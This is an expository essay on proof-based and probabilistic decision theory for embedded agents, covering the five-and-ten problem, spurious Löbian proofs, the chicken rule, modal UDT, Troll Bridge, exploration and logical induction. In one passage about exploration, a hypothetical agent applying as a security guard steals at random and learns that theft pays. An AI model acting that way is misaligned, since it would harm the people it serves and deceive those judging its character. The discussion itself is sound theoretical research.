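
Suppose X is provable. The searcher then finds a proof and passes it to the agent, which checks that it is valid and takes action 1. The payoff is 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because the agent takes no other action. So if X is provable, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, and the agent gets 5 instead of 10.

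The proof has to contain X, so X can't quote the proof in full. Instead, X refers to the proof as whatever the searcher returns, and quining lets X and the searcher refer to each other.

The agent in this example checks the proof correctly and still does badly. Slepnev concludes that valid arguments "can make the agent choose arbitrary actions", so an agent can't rely on just any source of valid proofs. In 2010 Slepnev had made a similar point about statements that are true but unproved. The later example shows that the problem remains even when the agent insists on proof.

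### Why searching for short proofs first is no general cure

Slepnev points out that someone could build a badly behaved searcher by accident. An obvious precaution is to check short proofs first and take whichever action has the higher payoff in the first proof that covers both. This works in the simple universe above because the proofs that taking $5 yields $5 and taking $10 yields $10 are only a few lines long, while the spurious proof is longer because it has to go through Löb's theorem.

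The precaution of checking short proofs first fails when the universe is harder to predict. Slepnev's variation adds a long, complicated computation to the branch of the world program that returns 10. A genuine proof that the agent would get 10 now needs steps covering that computation. The spurious proof doesn't need those steps, because it relies on the fact that the agent never enters that branch, so its length stays about the same. If the computation is complicated enough, the spurious proof is shorter than the genuine one, and the agent finds it first.

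Slepnev notes that if the complicated branch returns 0 instead of 10, the agent may find the same sort of spurious proof and take action 1, which is now the right choice. Someone who saw only the agent's action couldn't tell that its reasoning was flawed.

Searching for proofs in random order doesn't solve the problem either. Alex Flint gives the example of a self-driving car in *agency and the unreliable autonomous car*. The fast route would get the car there at 1pm and the slow one at 2pm. The car considers three possible arrival times, so there are nine sentences that assign a time to each route. It shuffles them, tries to prove them one at a time, and stops at the first success. By chance, the first sentence is "if the car takes the slow route it arrives at 2pm, and if it takes the fast route it arrives at 3pm". A proof of that sentence would make the car take the slow route, and the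 sentence would then be true because the car never takes the fast one. Since the car can prove this, Löb's theorem implies that it can prove the sentence itself. It then takes the slow route without trying the sentence that gives the correct times.

Fallenstein describes an agent that avoids the problem, called a satisficer. It has a fixed goal, such as getting at least $7, and takes an action once it has proved that if it takes the action, it achieves the goal. Because it does take the action, the "if" part is true, so that statement can't be vacuously true. But someone has to set the goal in advance, and a satisficer whose goal is to get at least $3 might take either bill. An agent that wants the best option has to compare the one it takes with those it doesn't, and any conditional about an option it doesn't take has a false "if" part.

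### Is anything actually wrong?

Some readers doubt that the example shows a fault. In the comments on the forum version, Ian Televan argued that the five-and-ten agent isn't meant to maximise anything. Its program returns 5 if it can establish that x > y and 10 otherwise, and it does so correctly. Televan listed the four combinations of x, y and action that fit the two programs. In three of them the agent takes the $10, and in the fourth, x is 5, y is 0 and the agent takes the $5. Only the fourth has x > y, so 5 seemed a perfectly good answer to him.

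Demski agreed that the program doesn't compute a maximum incorrectly. The problem doesn't give it a function from actions to payoffs to maximize. But an agent design is supposed to do well, and this one takes $5 when it could have $10. Demski thought that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs might write such a program by accident, and said that "something like this was seriously proposed at some point".

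Fallenstein's 2013 note supports this. It discusses "meliorizers", agents that keep to a fallback action unless they can prove that another is better. They look more realistic than maximisers, because an agent in a complicated world can rarely prove that any action is best. The five-and-ten agent is a meliorizer with the $10 as its fallback. When a reader of the car story complained that its designers couldn't have been trying to pick a route, Flint answered that their method can seem "very compelling". The method is to look for a proof of each action's consequences and take the action with the best ones.

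I think Demski has the stronger argument. Televan is right that the program does what its text specifies, but that is true of any program, including alphabetical decision theory. It doesn't show that the rule gives the agent a reason to prefer the $5. The agent's only ground for turning down the $10 is a conditional that is true because the agent turns down the $10.

As a repair, Televan also suggested taking a second version of the agent with its two outputs swapped and keeping only the values of x and y that fit both versions. This leaves only x = 5 and y = 10, which is correct. Demski replied that the agent could also solve the problem by ignoring its own source code and thinking only about the universe. But both solutions require separating the agent from the rest of the world first, and the aim was to do without that boundary.

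A commenter on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* argues that the trouble arises only because people replace the counterfactual "if" with the logical one so that they can reuse proof-based methods. The commenter finds it impressive that this substitution works as often as it does, and unsurprising that it sometimes fails. This diagnosis seems right, since P would be harmless if its second half had to describe what taking the $10 bill would actually bring in. But Slepnev's 2010 agent uses the same logical "if" and gets Newcomb's problem right, so the failure also depends on how an agent searches for proofs and when it acts.

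The logical "if" can make an untaken action look too good as well as too bad. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a procedure that evaluates a given program's options by going through the possible outcomes from best to worst and recommending the first option that provably leads to the current outcome. They apply it to a program that always returns Low, where the options High, Med and Low would yield 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Med, so it proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. The procedure may therefore recommend Med, although High is better.

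This can't happen when the procedure evaluates its own options, for much the same reason that Slepnev's agent can't prove what it will do. But Soares and Fallenstein think it's still unclear what it means to ask what would happen if a program that always returns "Low" chose "High". They wonder how complex a procedure has to be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it would qualify. They think it's far from obvious that logical implication is the right way to work out what would happen.

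## Does it help if the agent defies any proof of what it will do?

Once an agent proves that it won't take an action, it can prove that the action leads to anything at all, even that taking a $10 bill gains it nothing. One remedy is the chicken rule, which instructs the agent to take any action it has proved it won't take. This makes it impossible for the agent to prove that it won't take an action.

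Suppose the agent's proof system proved that the agent won't take the $5. The agent would then take the $5, and the system would have proved a falsehood. A sound system proves only truths, so it contains no such proof. With only two bills on offer, a proof that the agent takes the $10 would also prove that it doesn't take the $5, so an agent with a sound system can't prove which bill it will take and never has to defy a proof.

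Vladimir Nesov worked out the rule in April 2011 and phrased it as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". The rule's later name refers to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

### An agent with an oracle

Slepnev's 2010 agent already had some of this protection, but it depended on a limit on the length of proofs. Slepnev came to see that limit as a "magic constant" that nothing in the world program determines. In December 2011, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* replaced it with the chicken rule and an oracle that determines whether a proof exists in a system S, such as Peano arithmetic. Slightly reworded, the agent is:

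```
A():
  1. if S proves "A() does not return a" for some action a,
       return a
  2. for every action a, find a number u such that
       S proves "A() = a implies U() = u"
       (if some action has no such u, give up)
  3. return the action with the highest u
```

Slepnev showed that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The same argument works for the two bills, and it has two parts.

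First, S proves that taking the $5 yields $5 and that taking the $10 yields $10. Both proofs use only the text of U().

Second, S proves no other payoff for either bill. Suppose it also proved that taking the $10 yields nothing. The $10 bill can't yield both $10 and nothing, so S would prove that the agent doesn't take it. Step 1 would then make the agent take it, so S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, step 2 finds one payoff for each bill, and step 3 returns the $10.

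The Löbian argument for taking the $5 fails here because it relies on a proof whose conclusion becomes true when the agent finds it. If this agent found a proof that the $10 is worthless, it would take the $10 and make the conclusion false.

Slepnev first wrote that such a proof would make S inconsistent. A reader pointed out that the argument shows only that S would be unsound, and Slepnev corrected the post. The difference matters because a consistent system can still prove something false. The agent can't establish that its own system is sound, and Slepnev confirmed to another reader that S can't prove the second part of the argument.

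Slepnev uses the oracle to define the best action as the one S proves to have the highest payoff, provided S proves a payoff for every action. The definition makes sense in a deterministic world because "determinism is just out of the formal system's reach". A reader suggested assigning a payoff of zero to any action whose payoff can't be proved. Slepnev agreed that this would work as a program but was uncomfortable calling it optimal, because actions without provable payoffs often come up in games between players in different positions, and there was no good solution for those games.

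An agent might instead ignore proofs about its own action. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas proposed an agent that always allows itself an infinitely small chance of doing something else, so it never treats its own choice as certain. Garrabrant replied with a case in which the agent and a twin with the same code each choose between the $5 and the $10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent ignores the proof that it takes the $5, but it can still prove that its twin does, which makes the $10 look worthless. It can also prove that the twin does whatever it does, which makes the $10 look better. Because these results are incompatible, it falls back on the $5, and so does the twin. Gurkenglas answered that the twin's choice would also be slightly uncertain, so the agent could prove neither claim. Garrabrant preferred an agent that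 responds to any proof of what it will do by doing something else. Given enough time, that agent proves the correct payoff for each bill.

### Agents as formulas

Such agents are simpler to study in provability logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this logic as a way to investigate what theories of arithmetic can express about provability in a restricted language. Its formulas contain variables, connectives such as "and" and "not", and the box □. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* applied the logic to programs that read each other's code. In 2014 Slepnev translated the oracle agent into provability logic, and Benja Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire and others developed this version, which they called modal UDT.

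Modal UDT uses the same best-first search that Soares and Fallenstein tried on a program that always returns Low. For each outcome, it checks the actions in a fixed order, and if no action provably leads to any outcome, it takes a default action.

*From halting oracles to modal logic* shows how to turn an agent and its world into formulas. In its example, the world returns 10 if the agent takes a certain action and 5 otherwise. Let T mean "the agent takes the $10" and W mean "the world returns 10". The text of the world program gives

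W ↔ T

and the text of the agent, which looks for the $10 first, gives

T ↔ □(T → W).

Since W is equivalent to T, we can replace W with T to get T ↔ □(T → T), which describes T in terms of itself. By the fixed-point theorem of provability logic, if every T on the right of such a description is inside a box, the description has a solution that doesn't mention T, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. *A primer on provability logic* credits the paper on robust cooperation with the proof that such solutions are unique in Peano arithmetic. Here "T → T" is a logical truth and therefore provable, so T is true and the agent takes the $10.

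For longer descriptions, we can find the answer mechanically. Imagine an endless series of levels, starting at 0. At each level, □X is true if X is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □X is true there, even □(0 = 1). As we go up, each statement about the agent and its world eventually settles on true or false, and that is its real truth value. A statement that is true at every level is provable.

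Suppose modal UDT considers the $5 first. It checks whether the $5 provably yields 10, and then whether the $10 does.

| Level | Is "if it takes the $5, it gets 10" true at all lower levels? | Is "if it takes the $10, it gets 10" true at all lower levels? | The agent takes | It gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes (there are none) | Yes (there are none) | $5 | 5 |
| 1 | No | Yes | $10 | 10 |
| 2 and up | No | Yes | $10 | 10 |

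At level 0 everything counts as provable, so the first check succeeds and the agent takes the $5. That makes the first statement false at level 0, so the first check fails at level 1. The second statement is true at level 0 because the agent doesn't take the $10 there, and it is true from level 1 on because taking the $10 yields 10. So the agent actually takes the $10.

Peano arithmetic can't prove that this agent takes the $10, because the agent takes the $5 at level 0. If the agent considers the $10 first, as in the tutorial, it takes the $10 at every level, so its choice is provable. Modal UDT has no explicit chicken rule to prevent this.

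Soares and Fallenstein (2015) explain in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* why the rule is unnecessary. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that the agent won't take some action. It then also proves that if the agent takes this action, it gets the best outcome on the list, since a false "if" part implies anything. The agent looks for the best outcome first, so it takes either this action or another that provably leads to that outcome. It can't take this one, because arithmetic would then have proved a falsehood. So whenever the agent can rule out one of its actions, it takes another and gets the best outcome.

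### What modal UDT can and can't solve

Fallenstein proved in 2014 that for every "provably extensional" problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent could get if it searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic with φ as an extra axiom. A problem is provably extensional if it is provable that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. This large class includes Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, because the definition allows the world to run the agent any number of times.

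The proof takes φ to be the complete list of which action leads to which outcome. With this list, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome. It can't first find a proof that some action leads to something even better, because it would then take that action and, since all its axioms are true, get an outcome that no agent can get.

By the working test, this is a weak form of optimality, because the agent's extra axiom is a table of payoffs that may be available only to the person who posed the problem. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the agent doesn't need the table. It can instead assume a strong enough form of consistency, namely that arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction, doesn't prove that it proves one, and so on for enough steps. This amounts to ignoring the lowest few levels, where the agent may behave strangely. The assumption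 doesn't involve payoffs, but the number of levels the agent has to ignore depends on the problem.

No version of modal UDT is optimal for every problem in the class. Fallenstein described an "evil" problem for each version, which punishes any agent that takes the action this version would take and rewards any agent that acts differently. The problem is provably extensional, and a simple agent that always takes the other action gets the reward. A version with stronger axioms can also get the reward, but it fails on its own evil problem.

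The theorem also doesn't cover worlds that react to what is provable about the agent. LaVictoire gave two examples. In the first world, the agent gets the good outcome if it provably takes action a, and in the second, if it provably doesn't. An agent that always takes a succeeds in the first, and one that never takes it succeeds in the second. But no agent that bases its choice only on what it can prove succeeds in both. To do so, it would have to take a at every level in the first world and at no level in the second. At level 0, however, everything counts as provable, so the agent gets the same answers about both worlds and makes the same choice.

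A predictor who relies on proofs instead of running the agent therefore falls outside the theorem, as do many games between agents that reason about each other. Chance is also a difficulty because, as Soares and Fallenstein note, the procedure can find the best action only if there is a proof that the action leads to a good outcome. They accept that the procedure needs an impossible oracle because they intend it as a definition of choosing well, not a practical program.

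### Troll Bridge

Even when the chicken rule keeps an agent from predicting itself, the agent may still reason badly about an action it won't take. The best-known example is Demski's *Troll Bridge*, based on results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic, the troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the purely logical version:

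```
U():
  if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic proves a contradiction
    then return -10
  if the agent crosses, return 10
  otherwise return 0
```

Arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction, so an agent that crossed without thinking would get 10.

Now consider an agent that takes the action with the highest provable payoff. It can easily prove that staying is worth 0, so it crosses only if it can prove that crossing is worth 10. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Peano arithmetic can reason as follows:

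1. Suppose B is provable, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Since it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is worth 10.
3. That result and B together prove that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But arithmetic can also verify that the proof in step 2 exists and that the agent crosses when it finds one. So it proves that the agent does cross.
5. Arithmetic has now proved a contradiction, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
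6. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent proves B and doesn't cross. Checking the levels gives the same result more quickly. At level 0 everything counts as provable, including a contradiction, so the agent crosses and the bridge explodes. From level 1 on, the agent stays. Since it crosses only at level 0, where the bridge explodes, "if it crosses, it gets −10" is true at every level.

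Demski accepts the agent's refusal to cross, because the bridge is safe only if arithmetic is consistent, and an agent that needs proof can't prove that. He objects that the agent is certain the bridge would explode if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure, and that it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Fallenstein had described a similar problem by March 2015 and traced it to the chicken rule. The rule guarantees that the agent's theory can't rule out any action. But the only situations consistent with the theory in which the agent takes a given action may be ones where it acts because it has "proved" that it won't. In that case, when the agent considers what would happen if it crossed, it is considering a situation in which its logic has failed. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent gets the agent across this bridge, but a troll who watches for contradictions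 in the stronger system can stop it again.

### A small risk that the agent won't take

The version with probabilities is more damaging, because here the agent makes the wrong decision. This agent gives probability 0 to anything that logic refutes. Like an EDT agent, it compares the expected payoff given that it crosses with the expected payoff given that it stays, and it stays if they are equal. The expected payoff given an action with probability 0 is undefined, so the agent also has a chicken rule, under which it takes any such action. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule.

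Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, since −10 is less than the 0 it would get by staying. So it crossed because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. Again, a proof that crossing leads to −10 would make crossing lead to −10, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof. The agent becomes certain that crossing leads to −10 and stays.

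The size of the loss makes no difference. If the explosion caused a loss of only 0.000001, the agent would still give up a gain of 10 to avoid it, even if it thought its logic was almost certainly consistent. It doesn't weigh the risk, because it has already concluded that the explosion would happen. An agent with limited reasoning ability has the same problem if it accepts the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. Demski also gives a version for agents that sometimes act at random to learn what happens.

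The agent resembles the EDT agent that won't pet a kitten because doing so is a sign of infection. It doesn't cross because crossing would be a sign of bad logic, even though staying doesn't improve its logic. Demski thinks the two agents reason in the same way, treating an action as if it were an observation and asking what else would then be true.

Demski describes the result as a catch-22. An agent without the chicken rule is vulnerable to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but adding the rule makes it vulnerable to Troll Bridge.

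### Can the agent get across?

Some readers think the agent is right not to cross. One commenter on *Troll Bridge* reasoned that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has proved its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent. Demski found this neither obviously mad nor obviously sane, and compared it to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, and that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, so the sacrifice would fail.

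The commenter replied that a player whose skill varies from day to day has good reason to be careful with moves that look tempting on bad days. Demski conceded this, but maintained that it makes no sense to expect bad moves after the sacrifice if the only reason it looks bad is that bad moves would follow. Demski also granted that the purely logical agent may have an independent reason to stay, since it knows it can't prove the bridge safe. The agent with probabilities lacks that reason, because it could cross as a calculated risk. This distinction seems right, and it makes the second version the stronger objection to the chicken rule.

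Another commenter thought that the agent's conditionals were correct only for an onlooker. If we know the agent's code and see the agent step onto the bridge, we should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't reason like this while deciding what to do. Demski agreed that this was the problem. It is hard to fix because the agent and the onlooker would use the same theorem.

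In *Troll Bridge*, Demski allows that the problem may be too hard, and that agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021), Demski considers several ways to avoid it. One is to let the agent respect logic a little less strictly, so that a proof doesn't immediately make the agent certain of its conclusion. This can block the Löbian argument, but then an agent with better beliefs makes worse decisions. Demski also finds no principle that would tell the agent to be lax in just this case.

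A second way out is to separate counterfactuals from conditionals. The agent could then prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect, counterfactually, to gain 10 by crossing. But Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept and that is sure to lose it money.

Demski therefore favours a compromise in which the two kinds of expectation agree in situations that really occur but can differ in hypothetical ones. Suppose the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. The Löbian argument starts by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation then drops, but its counterfactual one can stay at 10, so it still crosses, for a good reason, and the bridge holds. A proof that crossing is bad no longer makes crossing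 bad, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. This gives the right answer, but it assumes that the two expectations agree. Demski had no procedure to ensure this and wrote that the details were still to be worked out.

More recent work bears on the problem only indirectly. The bounded version of Löb's theorem that Duclaux and colleagues proved in 2026 weakens the hope that limiting the length of proofs will block Löbian arguments. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski asks which properties of agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT, would persist if the agents could modify themselves, but an agent could preserve its way of deciding and still be wrong about the bridge.

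### Acting against one's own algorithm

The chicken rule looks odd to an agent that finds it in its own code, because it tells the agent to take an action if it proves that it won't, whether or not the action is good. An agent at the edge of a roof, for example, would have to jump if it ever proved that it wouldn't. An onlooker can conclude that the rule will never be triggered, but the agent can't prove this because it can't prove that its own logic is sound.

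People may not need such a rule. In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Konstantin Surkov pointed out that people reason about their own actions and take the $10 without difficulty. Demski answered that someone who knows they will take the $10 might believe absurd things about taking the $5, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. These beliefs do no harm because they concern the bill the person leaves behind, but an agent that has settled on the $5 could believe equally absurd things about the $10 and end up with less money.

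Shmi, another commenter, thought an agent that knows what it will do has nothing left to consider. It examines its algorithm, sees that the algorithm takes the $10, and stops there. An agent that took the $5 would be a different agent. Shmi accepted that this view means giving up "the delusion of making conscious decisions".

Nesov asked why the agent would examine its algorithm at all if the result couldn't affect its decision. Nesov wrote that "nothing stops you" from taking the $5 after finding that you will take the $10, and gave the chicken rule as an example. Shmi objected that this made no sense, because the agent would have to act contrary to its own algorithm.

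Nesov replied that the agent can do so "for a certain value of 'can'". If the agent would respond to a prediction by doing the opposite, the situation in which it receives that prediction never occurs. The agent doesn't know this in advance, so it needs a response ready for every prediction it might receive. Nesov described the chicken rule as "making the present situation impossible when you don't like it". Shmi thought a false prediction just meant that the agent needed "a better algorithm analyzer".

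Shmi is right that no program departs from its own code, but the code may include instructions for what to do with a prediction. Consider a program that asks for a prediction of which bill it will take, then takes the other one. An onlooker can predict its choice correctly if they keep the prediction secret. But nobody can give the program a correct prediction, however good their analyser, because the program makes any prediction it receives false. For such a program, Shmi's advice to look up the answer and stop there can't be followed.

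The drawback of Nesov's defence is that an agent that finds a proof of its own choice has to treat its present situation as one that may never happen, and act to make sure it doesn't. A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* had wondered whether an agent could use the rule to make itself incomprehensible to its own logic, as "an act of then-mysterious free will". By the working test, this does leave the agent with more than one option, but only because the agent has arranged not to know which one it will take. Troll Bridge shows that the agent may still reject an option for bad reasons.

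The chicken rule may protect a real agent even less. Garrabrant warned that it was designed for a deductively closed system, meaning one that contains every consequence of whatever it proves. A program that tries proofs in random order might prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without proving "I take the $5". Only a proof of the first sentence that the agent takes the $5, stated on its own, triggers the rule, so the agent can use the longer sentence to complete the same Löbian argument. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and has to act before it has drawn every conclusion, so it is always at risk of missing the proofs that the rule is meant to catch while still finding the one that keeps it off the bridge.

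## Do probability and experience do better than proof?

Proof-based agents get into trouble because a conditional about an action they don't take is too easy to prove. An agent that uses probabilities seems better placed. It doesn't ask what taking the $5 implies, only how much money to expect given that it takes the $5. The usual definition of a conditional probability is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

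Let A be "the agent takes the $5" and B be "the agent gets $5". The probability of B given A is P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent knows that it will take the $10, then P(A) = 0. "A and B" can't be more probable than A, so its probability is also 0, and the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Unless conditional probability is a basic notion instead of a ratio, probability theory gives the agent no answer about the $5, whereas logic gives it too many.

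Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent can't avoid this problem. Probability theory assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, and what a program returns is a logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own code already knows its action. An agent with less reasoning power can have the same problem if it works out its action before acting.

### Why a little doubt isn't enough

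An obvious remedy is for the agent never to be certain what it will do. Even if it knows its program perfectly, it can't know that its hardware will run the program correctly. If it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to taking the $5, it no longer divides by zero.

The answer may still be useless. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and an agent with damaged circuits would probably do a lot of other harmful things. Given that it goes right, the agent should expect disaster, so it goes left. The conditional probability is correct, but the expected disaster comes from the damage, not the path. The right path might be much better, and an agent that goes left only for this reason has made a mistake and is in the same position as the EDT agent that won't pet a kitten.

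Uncertainty about which problem it faces doesn't help an agent much either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the usual spurious proof about that case.

### Learning by trying

An agent that explores occasionally takes each action, at unpredictable times, to learn its consequences. Suppose it goes right by design on one trip in a thousand, while cosmic rays damage it and send it right on one trip in a million. It then goes right about a thousand times undamaged for every time it does so damaged, so its expectations about the right-hand path come to reflect the path rather than the damage.

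The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could tell that today was an ordinary day, the probability of going right today would again be 0. It could also treat ordinary days as a separate case and apply nothing it had learned by exploring. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version of the chicken rule in which the agent takes a different action when it is too sure of what it will do, rather than when it has a proof.

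Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an explorer applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. A rare, random theft may go well for the explorer, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or doesn't think a one-off anomaly is worth punishing. The explorer learns from this that stealing has good results. But if it then starts stealing routinely, the interviewer will see this and won't hire it.

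In Newcomb's problem, an agent that learns from experiments can settle on the worse choice even though all its observations are accurate. Suppose the predictor foresees the agent's normal choice but not its experiments. An agent that normally takes one box gets $1,000,000, and when it experiments with taking both, it gets $1,001,000. It concludes that taking both is better and starts doing so normally, but then it gets only $1,000. When it now experiments with taking one box, it gets nothing, because the predictor has left that box empty. These results seem to confirm that taking both is better.

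### Chances too small to happen

In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Gurkenglas proposed an agent meant to get the benefits of exploration without experimenting. The agent always keeps an infinitely small chance ε of taking the other bill, so it never divides by 0, and in practice it never takes the unlikely action.

The agent looks for a proof that its payoff is a weighted average of what the two bills yield, with its probabilities as the weights. Suppose it found a spurious proof that the $5 yields $5 and the $10 yields nothing. It would take the $5 with probability 1 − ε and the $10 with probability ε. The proof implies an expected payoff of 5(1 − ε), or 5 − 5ε, but the actual expected payoff would be 5(1 − ε) + 10ε, or 5 + 5ε. Since acting on the proof would make its conclusion false, Löb's theorem no longer gives such a proof.

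Garrabrant replied that this was exploration and not just uncertainty, since an agent with no real chance of acting differently would have no justification for doubting its choice. Ordinary exploration is also risky, because some experiments, such as switching oneself off, can't be undone. An agent could avoid this risk by simulating worlds in which its random source came out differently and learning from those. But this works only if the environment doesn't simulate those worlds too, since it could then punish the agent in one world for what it did in another. In Garrabrant's view, promising the agent that its random bits affect nothing except its own choice gives it a ready-made causal counterfactual, and amounts to implementing CDT.

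The weighted average can also mislead because it assumes that the agent's expected payoff changes in a straight line with its probabilities. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins if the choices match. Suppose the opponent is a predictor who knows the agent's probability p of choosing heads but not the choice itself. If p is below ½, the predictor picks heads and the agent wins with probability p. Otherwise the predictor picks tails and the agent wins with probability 1 − p. An agent at p = 0.2 that assumed a straight line would see its chances rise with p and move to p = 1, where it always loses. Gurkenglas answered that each value of p should count as a separate option, in which case the agent correctly picks ½. Garrabrant objected that the agent has to find out which of these descriptions fits, which means finding out how far it controls the prediction.

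Garrabrant's twin, whom the agent has to match to get anything, raises the same problem. A proof about the twin's choice is formally a proof about the environment, so an agent that ignores only proofs about itself still uses that proof. Gurkenglas replied that if the twin has its own ε, the two match with probability 1 − 2ε + 2ε², and an agent that takes the $10 can expect 10(1 − ε)² + 5ε², which is about 10. The arithmetic is right if the two chances are independent, but somebody has to build that independence into the problem, which is another way of separating the agent from the world.

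### Betting on what nobody has proved yet

Ordinary probability does not allow doubt about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the laws of probability require anyone to be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to be reasonable while still unsure of such things.

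"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 75 cents corresponds to a probability of 75%. Every day a slow process of deduction adds some theorems to a public list, and the market publishes new prices. Traders are programs that use past and present prices to choose what to buy and sell. A trader may run for longer each day, but its running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

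Suppose the market keeps selling shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one a day. Once the theorem is on the list, every purchase makes a 50-cent profit, so the trader gains without limit after risking a limited amount. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit in this way. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable one exists for any process of deduction. Roughly, their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and sets each day's prices so that this trader has nothing to gain.

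Several guarantees follow from this one requirement. The price of every sentence converges, and in the limit the prices form a consistent probability distribution. If the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents for large n. Theorems can also reach high prices before they are proved. If a sequence of theorems is quick to write down but increasingly slow to prove, then from some day on, the nth theorem has a high price by day n, even if its proof won't appear for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of them.

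The market can also price sentences about its own prices. One example is a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. Traders profit by buying it below 50 cents and by selling it at 50 cents or more. If they could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. The definition therefore requires a trader's orders to change gradually as prices change, which guarantees a price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells. In effect, traders see prices with slightly limited precision. With this restriction, a logical inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

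It also comes to trust its axioms, which a proof-based agent can't do by proof. But confidence in its logic isn't enough to get an agent across Troll Bridge, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't offer their algorithm as a way to make decisions. An agent that maximised expected payoff at the market's prices would have the old problem in a new form. If it reliably takes the $10, "the agent takes the $10 on day n" is a sequence of theorems, so the price of "the agent takes the $5 on day n" goes to 0. The expected payoff of the $5 then depends on the ratio of two prices that both go to 0. A trader who is wrong about what the $5 would bring loses nothing, because the agent never takes the $5 and so nobody has to pay out.

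### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, confirm that counterfactuals make this approach fail and that randomising would repair it. They don't think rational agents should have to randomise, so they drop the counterfactuals instead. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions, and for each one the theory defines a reward only for the option the agent takes.

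The agent consults a collection of hypotheses. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is rational in the paper's sense if it meets two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting that hypothesis only if it has tested it by following its recommendations and the rewards have fallen further and further short of the promises.

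An auction produces this behaviour. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder determines what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore loses wealth and eventually can't outbid the others. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that has lost its wealth can bid again from time to time.

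In a repeated five-and-ten problem, the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect $10" breaks even whenever it wins the auction, while "take the $5 and expect $10" loses $5 each time it wins. A hypothesis based on a spurious proof might recommend the $5 and promise $5. That promise is accurate, but the bid is too low to win. The proof's false claim that the $10 is worth nothing doesn't affect the auction, because a hypothesis makes promises only about the option it recommends.

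In general, if an option can be efficiently recognised as paying at least a certain amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount in the limit. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Its tests are part of its program, so a predictor who runs the program foresees them. When the agent tests the hypothesis that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, it finds the opaque box empty, so the test doesn't mislead it as a random experiment would.

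Oesterheld and colleagues' agent can also handle a problem that no logically omniscient agent can. Option a₀ gives a reward of ½, while a₁ gives 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would know its own choice, and would then prefer the other option. Their agent never learns what a₁ would have given when it takes a₀. Whenever it takes a₁, it gets 0, so it settles on a₀.

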